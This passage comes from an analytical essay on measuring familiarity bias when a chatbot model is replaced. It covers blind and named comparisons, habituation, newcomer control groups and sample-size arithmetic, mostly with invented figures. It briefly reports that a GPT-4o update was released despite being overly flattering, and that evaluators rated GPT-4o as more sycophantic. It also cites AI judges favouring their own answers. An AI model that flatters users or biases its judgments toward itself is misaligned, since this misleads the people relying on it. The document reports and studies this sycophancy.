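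On the other view, someone who gets worse answers this week has lost something, whatever the cause. If a lawyer's tested prompt for summarising contracts starts to produce summaries that miss clauses, the lawyer has to notice, fix the prompt and test it again, and may already have sent a client a faulty summary. Participants in the image experiment had only one task, could compare their results with a target on the screen, and had the chance of a bonus. Most users have many prompts and no target, so they may adapt more slowly or not at all.

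Both views can be right because they concern different questions. The extra work comes from the user's history with the old model, so a lower rating that results from it reflects familiarity bias and is not evidence that the successor is a worse model. The work is still a reasonable complaint about the replacement. How much weight that complaint deserves depends largely on whether users keep the successor long enough to recover the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user spends six hours rewriting prompts and the successor then saves 20 minutes a week. The user breaks even after 18 weeks. If another model arrives after 12 weeks and requires the same work again, the user has spent six hours to save four, and will keep losing time if the pattern continues. Bansal and colleagues raise a similar concern about retraining experts every time a system changes.

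The developer can measure how long users take to adjust by following them for several weeks. It can also reduce the effort of adjusting by rewriting common prompts once and offering them to everyone, so that thousands of people don't each have to do it. Users should be able to see and refuse the new versions, because rewriting prompts without telling them eliminated more than half of the gain for DALL-E 3's users.

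## Comparing the models with and without their names

Established users may still vote against a new model after engineers have fixed its defects and rewritten old prompts for it. Some of those votes may depend on knowing which model is which. A developer can measure this label effect (L in the earlier accounting) by showing people the same pairs of answers but hiding the models' names from some of them. If the new model does better when the names are hidden, seeing the names is leading some people to vote against it.

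No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing the models' names changes how people who are used to one version of a chatbot compare it with a newer one. The evidence about the size of the effect is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments with other kinds of label and from blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 that had no second group who saw the names.

### Setting up the test

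The developer randomly divides established users into three groups. The first group sees two answers marked only A and B. The second sees which model wrote each answer. The third sees the names swapped, so the new model's answer appears under the old model's name. Everyone picks the answer they prefer.

All three groups should see the same pairs of answers, which the developer generates in advance. Otherwise one group could happen to get better answers from the successor than another group did. Both answers should appear at the same moment, because a difference in speed could reveal which model is which. The developer also randomises which answer appears on the left. If people tend to pick the left-hand answer and the successor's is always there, the successor gains votes regardless of its quality.

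Each person should be in only one group, because someone who has just read ten answers with the names attached has had practice telling the models apart and can use it when the names are removed.

### The label effect in an invented release

Suppose, in an invented release, that each group has 1,000 established users and each user votes once. When the names are showing, 39% choose the successor. When the names are hidden, 46% do. The label effect is the difference, 7 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

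1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,000 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points. The names are very probably costing the successor votes, but the loss could be anything from 2.7 to 11.3 points. To get the margin down to 2 points, the developer would need about 4,700 users in each group.

Four votes each from 250 people carry less information than one vote each from 1,000 people, because one person's votes tend to be similar. The usual correction multiplies the margin of error by √(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of votes per person and r is the correlation between one person's votes. With four votes each and a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows from 4.3 to about 6 points, and the label effect is only just distinguishable from zero.

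The falsely named group provides a more precise estimate.

| Group (invented figures) | Name on the successor's answer | Share choosing the successor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully named | Successor | 39% |
| Blind | None | 46% |
| Falsely named | Incumbent | 53% |

If true names lower the successor's result by 7 points, swapped names should raise it by about 7. The gap between the two named groups therefore contains the label effect twice, so the developer halves it: (53 − 39) / 2 = 7. This also halves the margin of error, to about 2.2 points, without adding users.

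This works only if the effect is symmetrical, which the blind group lets us check. In the invented figures, the blind group's 46% is halfway between the 39% with true names and the 53% with swapped names. If only 48% of the group shown swapped names had chosen the successor's answer, true names would have lowered its share by 7 points, while swapped names would have raised it by only 2. One likely reason is that some users noticed that the answer under the incumbent's name didn't read like the incumbent's and stopped believing the names.

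With true names shown, the successor is 11 points short of an even split. With the names hidden, it is still 4 points short, so the names account for the other 7. The 4-point figure has a margin of about 3 points, so the shortfall with hidden names could be anywhere between 1 and 7 points.

Some of the 7-point drop may come from bad reviews or anger at the company, which are not familiarity bias. The developer can test this by adding a group that sees the incumbent's real name and an invented name for the successor. If the successor's share returns to 46%, its reputation probably caused the drop. If the share stays at 39%, users are probably favouring the incumbent's name over any other. Only this second result suggests attachment to the old model, though some users may just be wary of an unfamiliar name.

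### Experiments with people and labels

The closest experiment with real model names comes from Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They randomly assigned 162 people in the United States to one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person read a page describing either that model or a different one from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. The page gave the model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Participants then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a job-application message and invent funny acronyms.

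The descriptions affected opinions before anyone had used the models. People who thought they had a better model than they did rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among people who thought they had a worse one. The first group also gave higher ratings for how useful and easy to use it would be, at 4.21 compared with 3.96 on a five-point scale. After three tasks both gaps had narrowed but not closed. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people had used. However, GPT-5 graded that work, and its grades agreed only loosely with those of human graders, who also agreed only loosely with each other.

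In this experiment the more impressive names were also the newer ones. If newer names also impress users more when a company replaces a model, showing the names will help the successor, and L will be negative. The invented release instead assumes that attachment to the old model or bad publicity about the new one outweighs people's expectation that newer means better. That may be true of established users, but the experiment can't settle it. The effect of the descriptions was about the same for frequent and infrequent chatbot users, but the researchers didn't ask how much experience people had with the named models.

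The direction of the effect may also change with use. People who had expected too much lowered their ratings, and people who had expected too little raised them. Whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it predicted these changes, while the quality of the work predicted almost nothing. An ambitious launch could therefore increase goodwill toward the successor on the first day and reduce it a week later. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, Altman promised OpenAI's "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet" when the company launched GPT-5, and disappointment after the hype was among the complaints that grew most on Reddit afterwards. A test in which people vote once measures the label effect only on the day they vote.

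Morabito and colleagues also found that names can change how people use a model. On the acronym task, people who thought they had a better model sent more and shorter messages, and the acronyms they submitted were closer to the model's own wording. A test with prepared answers can't capture this effect because participants don't write prompts. To include it, a developer can let people chat with both models live. But people who see the models' names may then prompt differently and get different answers, so the measured label effect will combine changes in judgment with changes in use.

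The experiment also differs from the test described above in that no group rated a model without a name. The names came with scores, so the scores may have caused much of the effect. Each person also rated one model in a single session, while a user facing a replacement compares two. The researchers told participants about the false descriptions at the end. A developer who swaps names should do the same and use only volunteers, particularly after the anger over OpenAI switching models mid-conversation.

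A rating can have an effect even without a famous name. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), a study of energy labels for AI, 365 people in Britain chose between two fictional models, both called GREGALE. One had five stars for performance and the other three, but GPT-4o mini wrote the answers for both. When people also saw that the three-star version used less energy, 39.3% chose it. They later reported lower satisfaction than those who had chosen the five-star version (median 5.33 versus 6.00) and slightly lower quality, although both groups wrote a similar number of prompts of similar length. The lower rating may have made their experience worse, but participants chose their own version, and people who give up performance to save energy may also rate things differently.

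Other labels have had little effect on what people do. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before the conversation, the supposedly Chinese chatbot received less of the kind of trust people place in one another. But the label made no detectable difference to how much the chatbot changed participants' minds. If model names work similarly, a named comparison may reflect suspicion that fades once people start using the successor. The participants had no history with either chatbot, though, because both names were new to them.

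A couple of experiments have compared labelled and unlabelled text, but the labels distinguished people from AI rather than one model from another. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed people answers to popular questions and told a random half of the participants whether a person or an AI had written each one. People tended to prefer the AI's answers, but this preference was significantly weaker among those who knew the source. A developer should look for the same pattern in a successor, which would do well when the models are unnamed and badly when they are named.

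The second experiment, *Label Over Logic?* (2026), asked people to evaluate arguments that could contain logical fallacies. Among 415 participants who correctly remembered the label they had seen, the average overall rating was 3.90 for text labelled as human, 3.14 for text labelled as AI and 3.02 for text with no label. Compared with no label, the AI label hardly changed ratings, while the human label raised them by almost a point. This suggests that people were marking up text labelled as human rather than marking down text labelled as AI. A developer with only the two labelled groups would have seen the gap of 0.76 between them but could not have told which explanation was right. The same could happen with two models, and a blind group would reveal it if people rated each answer as well as choosing between them.

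### Why AI judges are a poor substitute

Recruiting thousands of users is expensive, so a developer might prefer to show the names to a language model acting as judge. Studies of such judges have conflicting results. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write 30 blog posts and then judge them with no names, true names and two sets of false names. Posts did better under the name "Claude" and worse under "Gemini", whichever model had written them. Claude picked its own posts as best 60% of the time under its own name and about 18% under Gemini's. Across the study, false names changed the share of votes by up to 50 points but ratings of specific qualities by no more than 12.

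Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that names had almost no effect on a different measure, how much models favour their own answers. Eight models answered questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. On the 200 questions used to test the effect of names, models that couldn't see the names ranked their own answer 1.24 positions higher than the other models ranked it. When the names were shown, this gap fell slightly, to 1.15 positions.

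These two results may not contradict each other. Ansari's measure compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of it. If the name "Claude" moved an answer up by one position for every judge, the difference between the judges would stay the same, so the measure would not show the effect. Saraf and colleagues would have detected it, but their votes covered only ten titles.

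*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that the effect of knowing a model's name depended on the topic and the judge. For example, two judges scored the Indian model Sarvam M 7.0 and 5.2 points higher on questions about the international dispute over computer chips when they knew which model had answered. On political questions, another judge scored one of OpenAI's models 1.56 points higher, but that result came from just nine questions.

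Even if these studies agreed, their results would be weak evidence about users. *Label Over Logic?* reports that labels biased people's judgments of fallacies more than those of language models. An AI judge also hasn't become used to the incumbent over a year of use, so it can't have the bias the developer is trying to measure.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 without their names

After users protested against GPT-5, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, compared the new model with GPT-4o in a double-blind study. The company paid 490 evaluators, who spent 750 hours on 850 conversations. They wrote prompts on topics where personality matters, such as venting, casual chat and sensitive life advice. Each evaluator saw a response from each model, labeled A and B in random order, and rated both on 13 aspects before choosing between them. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of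 the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and 9% were ties.

Unlike Keeman and Keeman, who scored empathy automatically, this study used human judges and the chat version of the full GPT-5. GPT-4o's lead was small enough that chance could explain it. Five percentage points is about 42 conversations out of 850. If evaluators had been equally likely to prefer either model and the conversations were independent, the lead would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(850 × 0.91), or about 28 conversations. GPT-4o's lead is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations from zero (z ≈ 1.5), and chance would produce a lead at least that large, for either model, about one time in eight. Researchers usually require a z of at least 1.96, which would have taken about 1,400 conversations with the same percentages.

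Even if the percentages were 48.5 and 42.5 before rounding, z would be only 1.8, which is still below the usual threshold for significance. The conversations also probably weren't independent, since 490 people produced 850 of them. If evaluators who preferred GPT-4o once tended to prefer it again, the real uncertainty is greater than calculated here.

Surge AI calls the lead slight in its results but a clear preference in its conclusion, where it also says the findings support users' feeling that something was lost. "Slight" is more accurate. The company itself paid for the study and did not work with any AI lab, but it has a commercial interest in showing that human evaluators notice what other tests miss.

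The ratings of separate aspects are more informative than the overall vote. Evaluators rated GPT-4o as at least somewhat sycophantic in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. They found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent and less robotic, although they thought both models sounded robotic more than half the time. GPT-5 was better at asking follow-up questions, but these were often formulaic. In a conversation about a lack of success in dating, one evaluator preferred GPT-5 because it gave practical advice while GPT-4o only offered reassurance. Another valued GPT-4o because it seemed to understand how vulnerable they felt. The results look more like a difference in taste than a general decline from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

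Evaluators may also have had strong preferences despite the nearly even split. If half strongly preferred one model and half the other, the total would be the same as if everyone had been indifferent. Surge AI doesn't report whether individual evaluators kept choosing the same model. It also doesn't report how much they had used GPT-4o, so a small preference for GPT-4o could come from its quality or from their habits.

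An anonymous developer built a voting site where anyone could try a similar comparison. Visitors saw pairs of answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o without the models' names, voted in 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and then learned which model they had preferred. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Technical users tended to favour it, while people who wanted emotional support or creative help often favoured GPT-4o.

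Those figures include only people who chose to share their results, and some may have shared them because they were surprised. One person's result from a shorter version is also unreliable. Someone who likes both models equally has a 37.5% chance of choosing the same one at least four times in five rounds, and could easily mistake this for a real preference. The chance of choosing one model in at least the same proportion over 20 rounds, or 16 times, is only about 1%.

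The site's creator had also instructed both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". GPT-4o did slightly better in Surge AI's study, where its usual style was visible and the topics were personal, and slightly worse on the voting site, where much of that style was missing and the topics were mixed. This fits the idea that people liked GPT-4o mainly for its manner. But the two comparisons also involved different people and prompts, and both results were close to even.

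Neither comparison included a group that saw the models' names, so neither measured the label effect. The results make it less likely that GPT-5 was much worse for the average person in short exchanges, but they can't show how many of the protesters would have changed their minds if the names had been hidden.

### When users recognise the style

Hiding the models' names works only if users can't identify the models from their answers. In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), people who used an AI system to find matches could not reliably tell an older model from a newer, more accurate one. But they were looking at search results, and a chatbot's answers contain many more clues, such as emojis, headings and recurring phrases. Someone who has read a model's answers every day for a year may recognise them within a sentence.

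To find out, the developer can ask everyone in the blind group, after they vote, which answer they think the incumbent wrote, and should let them answer "I don't know". The table continues the example of the invented release, in which 460 of the 1,000 blind users chose the successor.

| Guess about which model is which (invented figures) | Users | Share choosing the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 40% |
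| Wrong | 200 | 55% |
| No idea | 300 | 50% |

Some of the 500 correct guesses were lucky. If people who guess at random are right half the time, the 200 wrong guesses imply about 200 lucky ones, so about 300 people recognised the models and were effectively in a named comparison. If the names affected them as much as everyone else, the measured difference of 7 points is only 70% of the true label effect, which would be 7 / 0.7 = 10 points. The successor would then have received about 49% in a blind group where nobody recognised the models.

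This correction is rough. It suggests that 7 points may be too low, but it should not replace that figure. The guesses are also hard to interpret because people make them after voting. Most people who guessed wrong had voted for the answer they believed came from the incumbent. They may have preferred it because they thought it was the incumbent's, or they may have liked it and then assumed their usual model wrote it. The developer can measure recognition more cleanly by asking a separate group of established users to identify the models without voting.

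The developer could instead make the answers harder to recognise, as the voting site's creator did, by giving both models the same length limit and removing headings and emojis. But this removes part of what the developer wants to compare. If users complain that the successor is cold and bureaucratic, a test that strips the warmth from the incumbent's answers can't show whether they are right. The developer could run the blind comparison with both natural and standardised answers. If the successor gets 46% of the votes with natural answers and 50% with standardised ones, it is probably losing votes because of its style, although part of the gain could also come from users recognising the models less often.

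### A sip and a whole can

The best-known warning about blind tests is New Coke, a sweeter recipe that replaced the old Coca-Cola recipe in April 1985. The company says that nearly 200,000 people had taken part in taste tests and had preferred the new recipe. Customers protested, and the company brought the old recipe back as Coca-Cola Classic after 79 days.

The backlash against New Coke, which had done well in blind taste tests, has several possible explanations. People often cite it as proof that brand matters more than taste, which is possible because a test without names can't measure how people feel about a name. A sweeter drink may also be more pleasant in a sip than in a whole can, day after day. And the company had taken the old drink off the shelves, so some customers may have objected to losing it more than to the new taste. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o combined the same possible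 causes, so New Coke is a useful precedent for a backlash after a favourable blind test but doesn't show what causes one.

Judging a chatbot by single answers is like judging a drink by a sip, and may not show whether people will still like it after long use. GPT-5's offers of a next step made it seem like a better listener to Surge AI's evaluators, but users could tire of the same form of offer by the hundredth conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm style lost some of its appeal with use.

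A blind test with prepared answers also lacks the user's own history. If the familiar model's answers draw on saved details about a person's children, illness or half-finished novel, the test leaves out something that person would miss. With the user's agreement, a developer could instead hide the model's name within the product for a week, keeping the user's saved memories and custom instructions in place. However, users would have more time to recognise the model, so recognition would be a bigger problem than in a test of single answers.

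### Tastes that survive a blind test

Hiding the models' names removes the label effect but not habituation (H in the earlier accounting), and this is the most serious limit of a blind comparison. Someone who is used to long, warm answers can prefer one without knowing which model wrote it. A developer who treats a blind vote by established users as neutral will count those users' habits as evidence against the new model.

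Ansari and colleagues found a loosely analogous preference in AI judges, which favoured their own answers about as much when they couldn't see who had written each answer as when they could. The researchers suggest that the judges were responding to features such as style and formatting. The study shows that a preference can be tied to a style closely enough for the name to make little difference, but it isn't evidence of habituation, because the judges didn't acquire their preference by using a product for months.

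A blind win for the successor is therefore easier to interpret than a blind loss. If 54% of established users choose the successor without knowing which model it is, they do so despite any habits that favour the incumbent. The developer can then be fairly confident that the successor is better for these users' tasks, unless they are enjoying the novelty. In the invented release, the 4 points that remain after the developer hides the names could mean that the successor is worse, that established users have acquired a taste for the incumbent, or that people with different tastes had already left. With more votes from the same users, the developer could measure the 4 points more precisely but still wouldn't know the cause, so it also needs votes from people with little or no history with the incumbent.

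## Using new users as a comparison group

People who have never used the old model have not formed habits around it. A developer can therefore give new and established users the same kind of blind comparison and measure how much better the new model does among new users. Samuelson and Zeckhauser reasoned similarly when they compared how readily new and long-serving Harvard staff chose newly offered health plans.

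Nobody seems to have published a study that uses new users as a comparison group for two versions of a chatbot, so the evidence on how well the method works is indirect. Most of it comes from experiments on websites.

### New and existing users on websites

When a website changes its menus, regular visitors are slower until they learn the new layout. Kohavi et al. (2012), writing about experiments at Microsoft, call this a primacy effect and point out that it favours the old version in an A/B test. Curiosity can have the opposite effect, because people click on a new feature to see what it does. They suggest calculating the result for new users only, to remove both effects.

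A team can also calculate the effect of a change separately for new and existing users. Suppose a new menu raises purchases by 3% among new users and lowers them by 1% among existing ones. Disrupted habits would explain this pattern, but so might other differences between the groups, because the team chose at random who saw the new menu, not who was new to the site. If existing users mostly buy different things, for example, the menu might suit those purchases less well.

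Habit can also make a change look better than it is. Microsoft once replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com homepage with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people who were used to reaching Outlook.com this way kept clicking because they were confused. New users would not have expected the button to open Outlook.com. Similarly, established users of a chatbot may send more messages after a release because their old prompts have stopped working.

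A difference between new and existing users can also be noise. Kohavi et al. warn that most suspected primacy and novelty effects are statistical artefacts, because early results come from few users and vary widely. In one of their examples, a metric seemed to improve steadily for four days even though both groups had the same version of the site. They also found no experiment in which a statistically significant loss became a significant gain once users got used to the change. Replacing a chatbot's model changes more of what people see than moving a menu does, so habits may matter more. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that established users who reject a new model will come to accept it.

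### When new users bring different tasks

In the invented release, new users choose the successor in 56% of blind comparisons and established users in 46%. Part of this ten-point gap comes from differences in what the two groups use the models for, not from habit. New users choose the successor 60% of the time for work but only 40% for personal talk, and work makes up 80% of their tasks, compared with 60% for established users.

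To remove this difference, the developer weights the new users' result for each kind of task by how often established users do that kind of task.

| Task mix applied to new users' votes (invented figures) | Work (60% choose the successor) | Personal talk (40% choose it) | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users' own mix | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56% |
| Established users' mix | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52% |

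If new users had the same mix of tasks as established users, they would choose the successor 52% of the time. The difference in tasks therefore accounts for 4 of the 10 points. In the earlier accounting, Q is 2 points, and the 6 points between 52% and 46% are habituation and selection together (H + S).

Reweighting makes the result less precise. If 1,000 new users cast one vote each, only 200 votes concern personal talk, but after reweighting they count for 40% of the total. The margin of error on the new users' share grows from about 3.0 to 3.4 points. With 1,000 established users, the margin on the 6-point gap is about 4.6 points. The gap is probably real, but the new users' 52% is too close to an even split to show that they prefer the successor.

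Two categories are also crude, because "work" might mean short emails for newcomers and long programming sessions for people who have learned what the incumbent can do. Finer categories would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer votes. If newcomers never bring a particular task, such as continuing a novel started with the incumbent last year, there are no votes to reweight. The developer then has to ask some newcomers to try that task, or admit that the comparison doesn't cover it.

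Using the incumbent may have shaped the established users' task mix. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who spent a month discussing personal topics with ChatGPT became more willing to take such topics to an AI. If the incumbent's warmth led people to confide in it, some of the 4 points that reweighting removes are also due to their history with it. Reweighting is still useful for estimating how the successor would do among newcomers if they brought the tasks that established users bring now.

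### Who counts as a new user

A new account doesn't always belong to a new user. Someone may have opened a second account or used the same model at work through another company's product. Websites that recognise visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser, have a similar problem because someone who deletes them looks like a new visitor. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that deleting cookies moves users between groups and biases estimates of what users have learned. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* also discusses unstable cookies.

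Counting established users as new makes the gap look smaller than it is. If they made up a quarter of the supposed newcomers in the invented release, the reweighted share would fall from 52% to 50.5% (0.75 × 52 + 0.25 × 46). The developer would then find a gap of 4.5 points instead of 6 and underestimate the effect of the incumbent.

The developer can screen people by asking which chatbots they have used, how often and how recently, before showing them any of the models' answers. If the study pays participants, the questions should cover several products so that nobody can easily guess which response will qualify them. With permission, the developer can also check its own account records, although these won't show use through other companies' products.

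It is hard to say how long ago someone must have stopped using the incumbent to count as new. After a 47-day experiment described by Kohavi et al., the groups kept visiting at different rates for about three weeks. In another case, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and they had not fully returned to their earlier behaviour after three months. Both cases concern search engine use, so they are only a loose guide to tastes in chatbots, but they suggest that asking whether people used the incumbent in the past month is not enough, and that people who tested it in an earlier study shouldn't count as new.

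Many people who are new to one chatbot have used another. Someone who spent a year with a terse rival may prefer a terse new model, while someone used to a chattier rival may prefer the model it replaces. Suppose newcomers from terse rivals choose the new model 59% of the time, and an equal number from chatty rivals choose it 45% of the time. Their average is 52%, but it depends on which rivals are popular and is a poor guide to what people without habits would prefer.

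People who have never used a chatbot may differ from established users in age, work or attitude to technology. It seems better to also accept newcomers who have used rival chatbots, record everyone's history and report the two groups' results separately. If the two groups vote alike, experience with rivals probably isn't distorting the result much.

### When the dissatisfied have left

Even perfect screening and task matching would not remove the selection effect, because established users are those who liked the incumbent enough to stay. Suppose 520 of 1,000 newcomers would prefer the successor and 480 the incumbent. Over the next year, 140 of the 520 and 100 of the 480 cancel, leaving 380 in each group. This modest difference in cancellation rates, 27% versus 21%, has lowered the successor's share from 52% to 50%.

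A product can also change who belongs to a group in less obvious ways. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, describe a test of job recommendations on LinkedIn members classed by the company's software as not actively looking for work. Better recommendations led some of them to view and click on more jobs, so the software reclassified them as active job seekers, which removed them from the experiment. An analysis of only the remaining members would have missed some of the people the recommendations had influenced most.

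Comparing users who have had the incumbent for one month, six months and a year doesn't solve the problem. If the successor's share falls steadily the longer people have used the incumbent, their tastes may be changing, or people who disliked the incumbent may have left. Sadeghi and colleagues describe the same problem in web experiments, where the people with the most days of exposure are probably the most loyal.

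The developer could also ask former users to vote. Counting their votes in proportion to how many people left would partly correct the bias caused by their absence. But their habits may have faded or been replaced by habits from a rival model, and the angriest former users are probably the least likely to respond.

### Assigning the first model at random

To separate habituation from selection, the developer can randomly assign half of the newcomers to use the incumbent for six weeks and the other half to go without it, for example on a waiting list. Everyone then votes on the same prepared pairs of answers without seeing the models' names. The pairs are 60% work and 40% personal talk, to match the established users' mix. The two halves had the same tastes on average when they signed up, so any difference between their votes comes from the six weeks or from chance.

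| Who votes (invented figures, all blind, same task mix) | Share choosing the successor |
|---|---|
| Newcomers who start without the incumbent | 52% |
| Newcomers after six weeks on the incumbent | 48% |
| Established users | 46% |

Six weeks of using the incumbent lowered the successor's score by 4 points, which is the estimated effect of habituation. The remaining 2 points of the 6-point gap are the estimated effect of selection.

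The estimate of selection is the weaker of the two, because nobody was randomly assigned to be an established user. The 2 points include the effects of every other difference between established users and the exposed newcomers. Many established users have had the incumbent for a year, so if tastes keep changing after six weeks, some of the 2 points are due to habituation. The developer can check this by assigning other newcomers to use the incumbent for two or twelve weeks. If the successor gets 48% after both six and twelve weeks, longer use is less likely to explain the remaining gap.

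Google used a similar design to measure how people's experience of adverts changes their willingness to click on them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe giving random groups different treatments, usually for about three months, and then showing all of them the same thing. Any difference in the groups' behaviour during this "post-period" had to come from what they had seen before. The blind vote in the chatbot test serves the same purpose as the post-period. The Google team reports that the method gave reliable and repeatable results, and that isolating such effects by statistical modelling alone had proved practically impossible. This supports the design, but a study of advert clicks can't show whether people acquire a taste for a model's style.

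Chen and colleagues at LinkedIn recommend a variant for measuring novelty. A company gives a new feature to a random half of its test group, waits until the effect is stable, and then gives it to the other half. The difference between experienced and first-time users shows how much familiarity matters. A developer could do this with a new model, but it would measure how people get used to that model, not how the old one shaped their tastes.

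Comparing users with people on a waiting list makes it hard to tell whether the users have become used to the incumbent or to chatbots in general. Six weeks with any chatbot might teach people to distrust long answers or to value good formatting. To find out, the developer could give a third group an unrelated model for six weeks. If that group chooses the successor 52% of the time, like the people on the waiting list, the 4-point drop is specific to the incumbent. If it chooses the successor only 48% of the time, the drop comes from using chatbots in general. People on the waiting list may also try a rival in the meantime, so the developer should ask them about this before they vote.

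### How many people the test needs

Researchers commonly want 80% power, which means that if the effect is as large as they expect, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With shares of 52% and 48%,

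n = 7.84 × (0.2496 + 0.2496) / 0.04² ≈ 2,450

so the developer needs about 4,900 people, each casting one vote. Even then, the margin of error on the 4-point difference is about 2.8 points, and true habituation could be anywhere between 1.2 and 6.8 points.

The number of people needed rises quickly for smaller effects because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting the 2-point selection effect with the same power would take about 9,800 exposed newcomers and 9,800 established users. With 2,450 exposed newcomers and the 1,000 established users from the earlier blind test, the margin of error on the 2-point estimate is 3.7 points. A developer with these results could say that habituation probably exists, but not that selection does.

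The developer would need fewer people if it gave the second group the successor for six weeks instead of putting them on a waiting list. If each model shifts its own users' votes by 4 points in its favor, the successor would get 48% of the votes from people used to the incumbent and 56% from people used to the successor. Detecting that 8-point gap takes only about 610 people in each group. The test would also be easier to run on ordinary sign-ups, because nobody would have to wait for a chatbot.

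The developer would then halve the gap to estimate habituation, but this is correct only if both models shift tastes equally, which is far from certain. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people came to enjoy warm versions of a model less over a month and cold versions slightly more. If these two models also shifted tastes unequally, the incumbent might account for 2 of the 8 points and the successor for 6. The developer could detect this by adding a group that had used neither model, but would need more participants.

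### People who leave before the vote

Random assignment makes the groups comparable when the test begins, but people who dislike the incumbent may leave before they vote. Suppose a fifth of the exposed group leave, and 60% of those who leave would have chosen the successor. If the whole group had voted, 48% would have chosen the successor, but among those who remain the share is (48 − 0.2 × 60) / 0.8 = 45%. The developer would then report 7 points of habituation instead of 4, with the extra 3 points coming from selection, which the experiment was supposed to keep out of this estimate.

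Recruiting more people doesn't correct this error. If the developer starts with about 3,060 people in each group, 2,450 will remain after a fifth leave, but the successor's share among the remaining people will still be 45%. If the developer knows nothing about how the missing fifth would have voted, the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. Using the incumbent could then have lowered the successor's share by as much as 16 points or raised it by as much as 4.

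Long studies of chatbots can lose far more people than that. Shi and colleagues analyzed only about 39% of the people who enrolled in their study. At that rate, the developer would have to recruit about 6,300 people for each group to end up with 2,450, and would know little about how the rest would have voted.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, show how results from only the users who stay can mislead. They simulated a streaming service that adds adverts between streams. Clicks per active user rose at first and then returned almost to normal, so the adverts seemed harmless in the long run. When the researchers also counted the users who had left, expected future clicks were lower with the adverts than without them. Because they built the extra departures into the simulation, it does not show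 how often this mistake happens.

For a preference test, the best remedy is to collect votes from people who have stopped using the model. The developer can keep the final vote short and pay participants separately for it, even if they didn't use the incumbent for all six weeks. The developer should then compare everyone assigned to the incumbent with everyone assigned to start without it. Including people who used the incumbent for only a few days will reduce the measured effect, but it will keep the two groups comparable.

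The developer should also check how many people in each group voted. LinkedIn similarly tests whether the number of users in each group matches the number it expected. One mismatch occurred because a better algorithm for suggesting contacts made people visit more often. Equal numbers don't guarantee that the groups are comparable, though, because one group may have lost people who dislike long answers while the other lost people who got tired of waiting.

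### Giving people a model that will soon disappear

The experiment deliberately lets people get used to a model the company is about to withdraw. For example, someone who started a six-week trial of GPT-5.6 on 11 November 2026 would finish on the day OpenAI plans to retire that model. Participants might build routines they soon have to abandon, and some might become attached, as people did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

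The developer can reduce this problem by running the experiment while every new customer still gets the current model. The group exposed to that model then gets what it would have received anyway, and only the people who wait or get the new model early are treated differently. Starting early also gives the developer the results before it has to decide on the release. However, the new model may not be finished by then, and results for an unfinished version may not apply to the one the developer releases.

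Before agreeing to take part, participants should know that the model may be withdrawn, and they should be free to stop or switch at any time. Knowing this may make them less willing to put effort into learning the model, so the test results may show less habituation than normal use would produce. Letting people switch also weakens the comparison. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since the alternative is to hide the retirement date from people who might make plans around the model.

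Personal conversations are the hardest case. The developer could exclude people seeking emotional support, which would protect the people most at risk. But habituation may be strongest among them, and an experiment limited to work tasks couldn't measure it. A compromise is to include personal topics for adults who aren't in distress, offer them continued access after the study if the company can provide it, and end the trial early if it seems to be harming people. Microsoft stopped even its msn.com button experiment midway, just to avoid annoying users.

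### What newcomers may miss

Established users can fairly object that new users judge on first impressions. A programmer who has used the old model for a year may know to check whether an answer handles empty files, while a new user may see only that both answers look tidy. If new users rate the new model well and established users rate it badly, the reason may be that established users notice more.

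OpenAI mistakenly released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering because users in an A/B test seemed to like it, even though some expert testers had doubts. Those users were not necessarily new to ChatGPT, so the case is only indirect evidence about newcomers. But a developer who dismissed the experts' doubts as a preference for the model they were used to would have made the same mistake.

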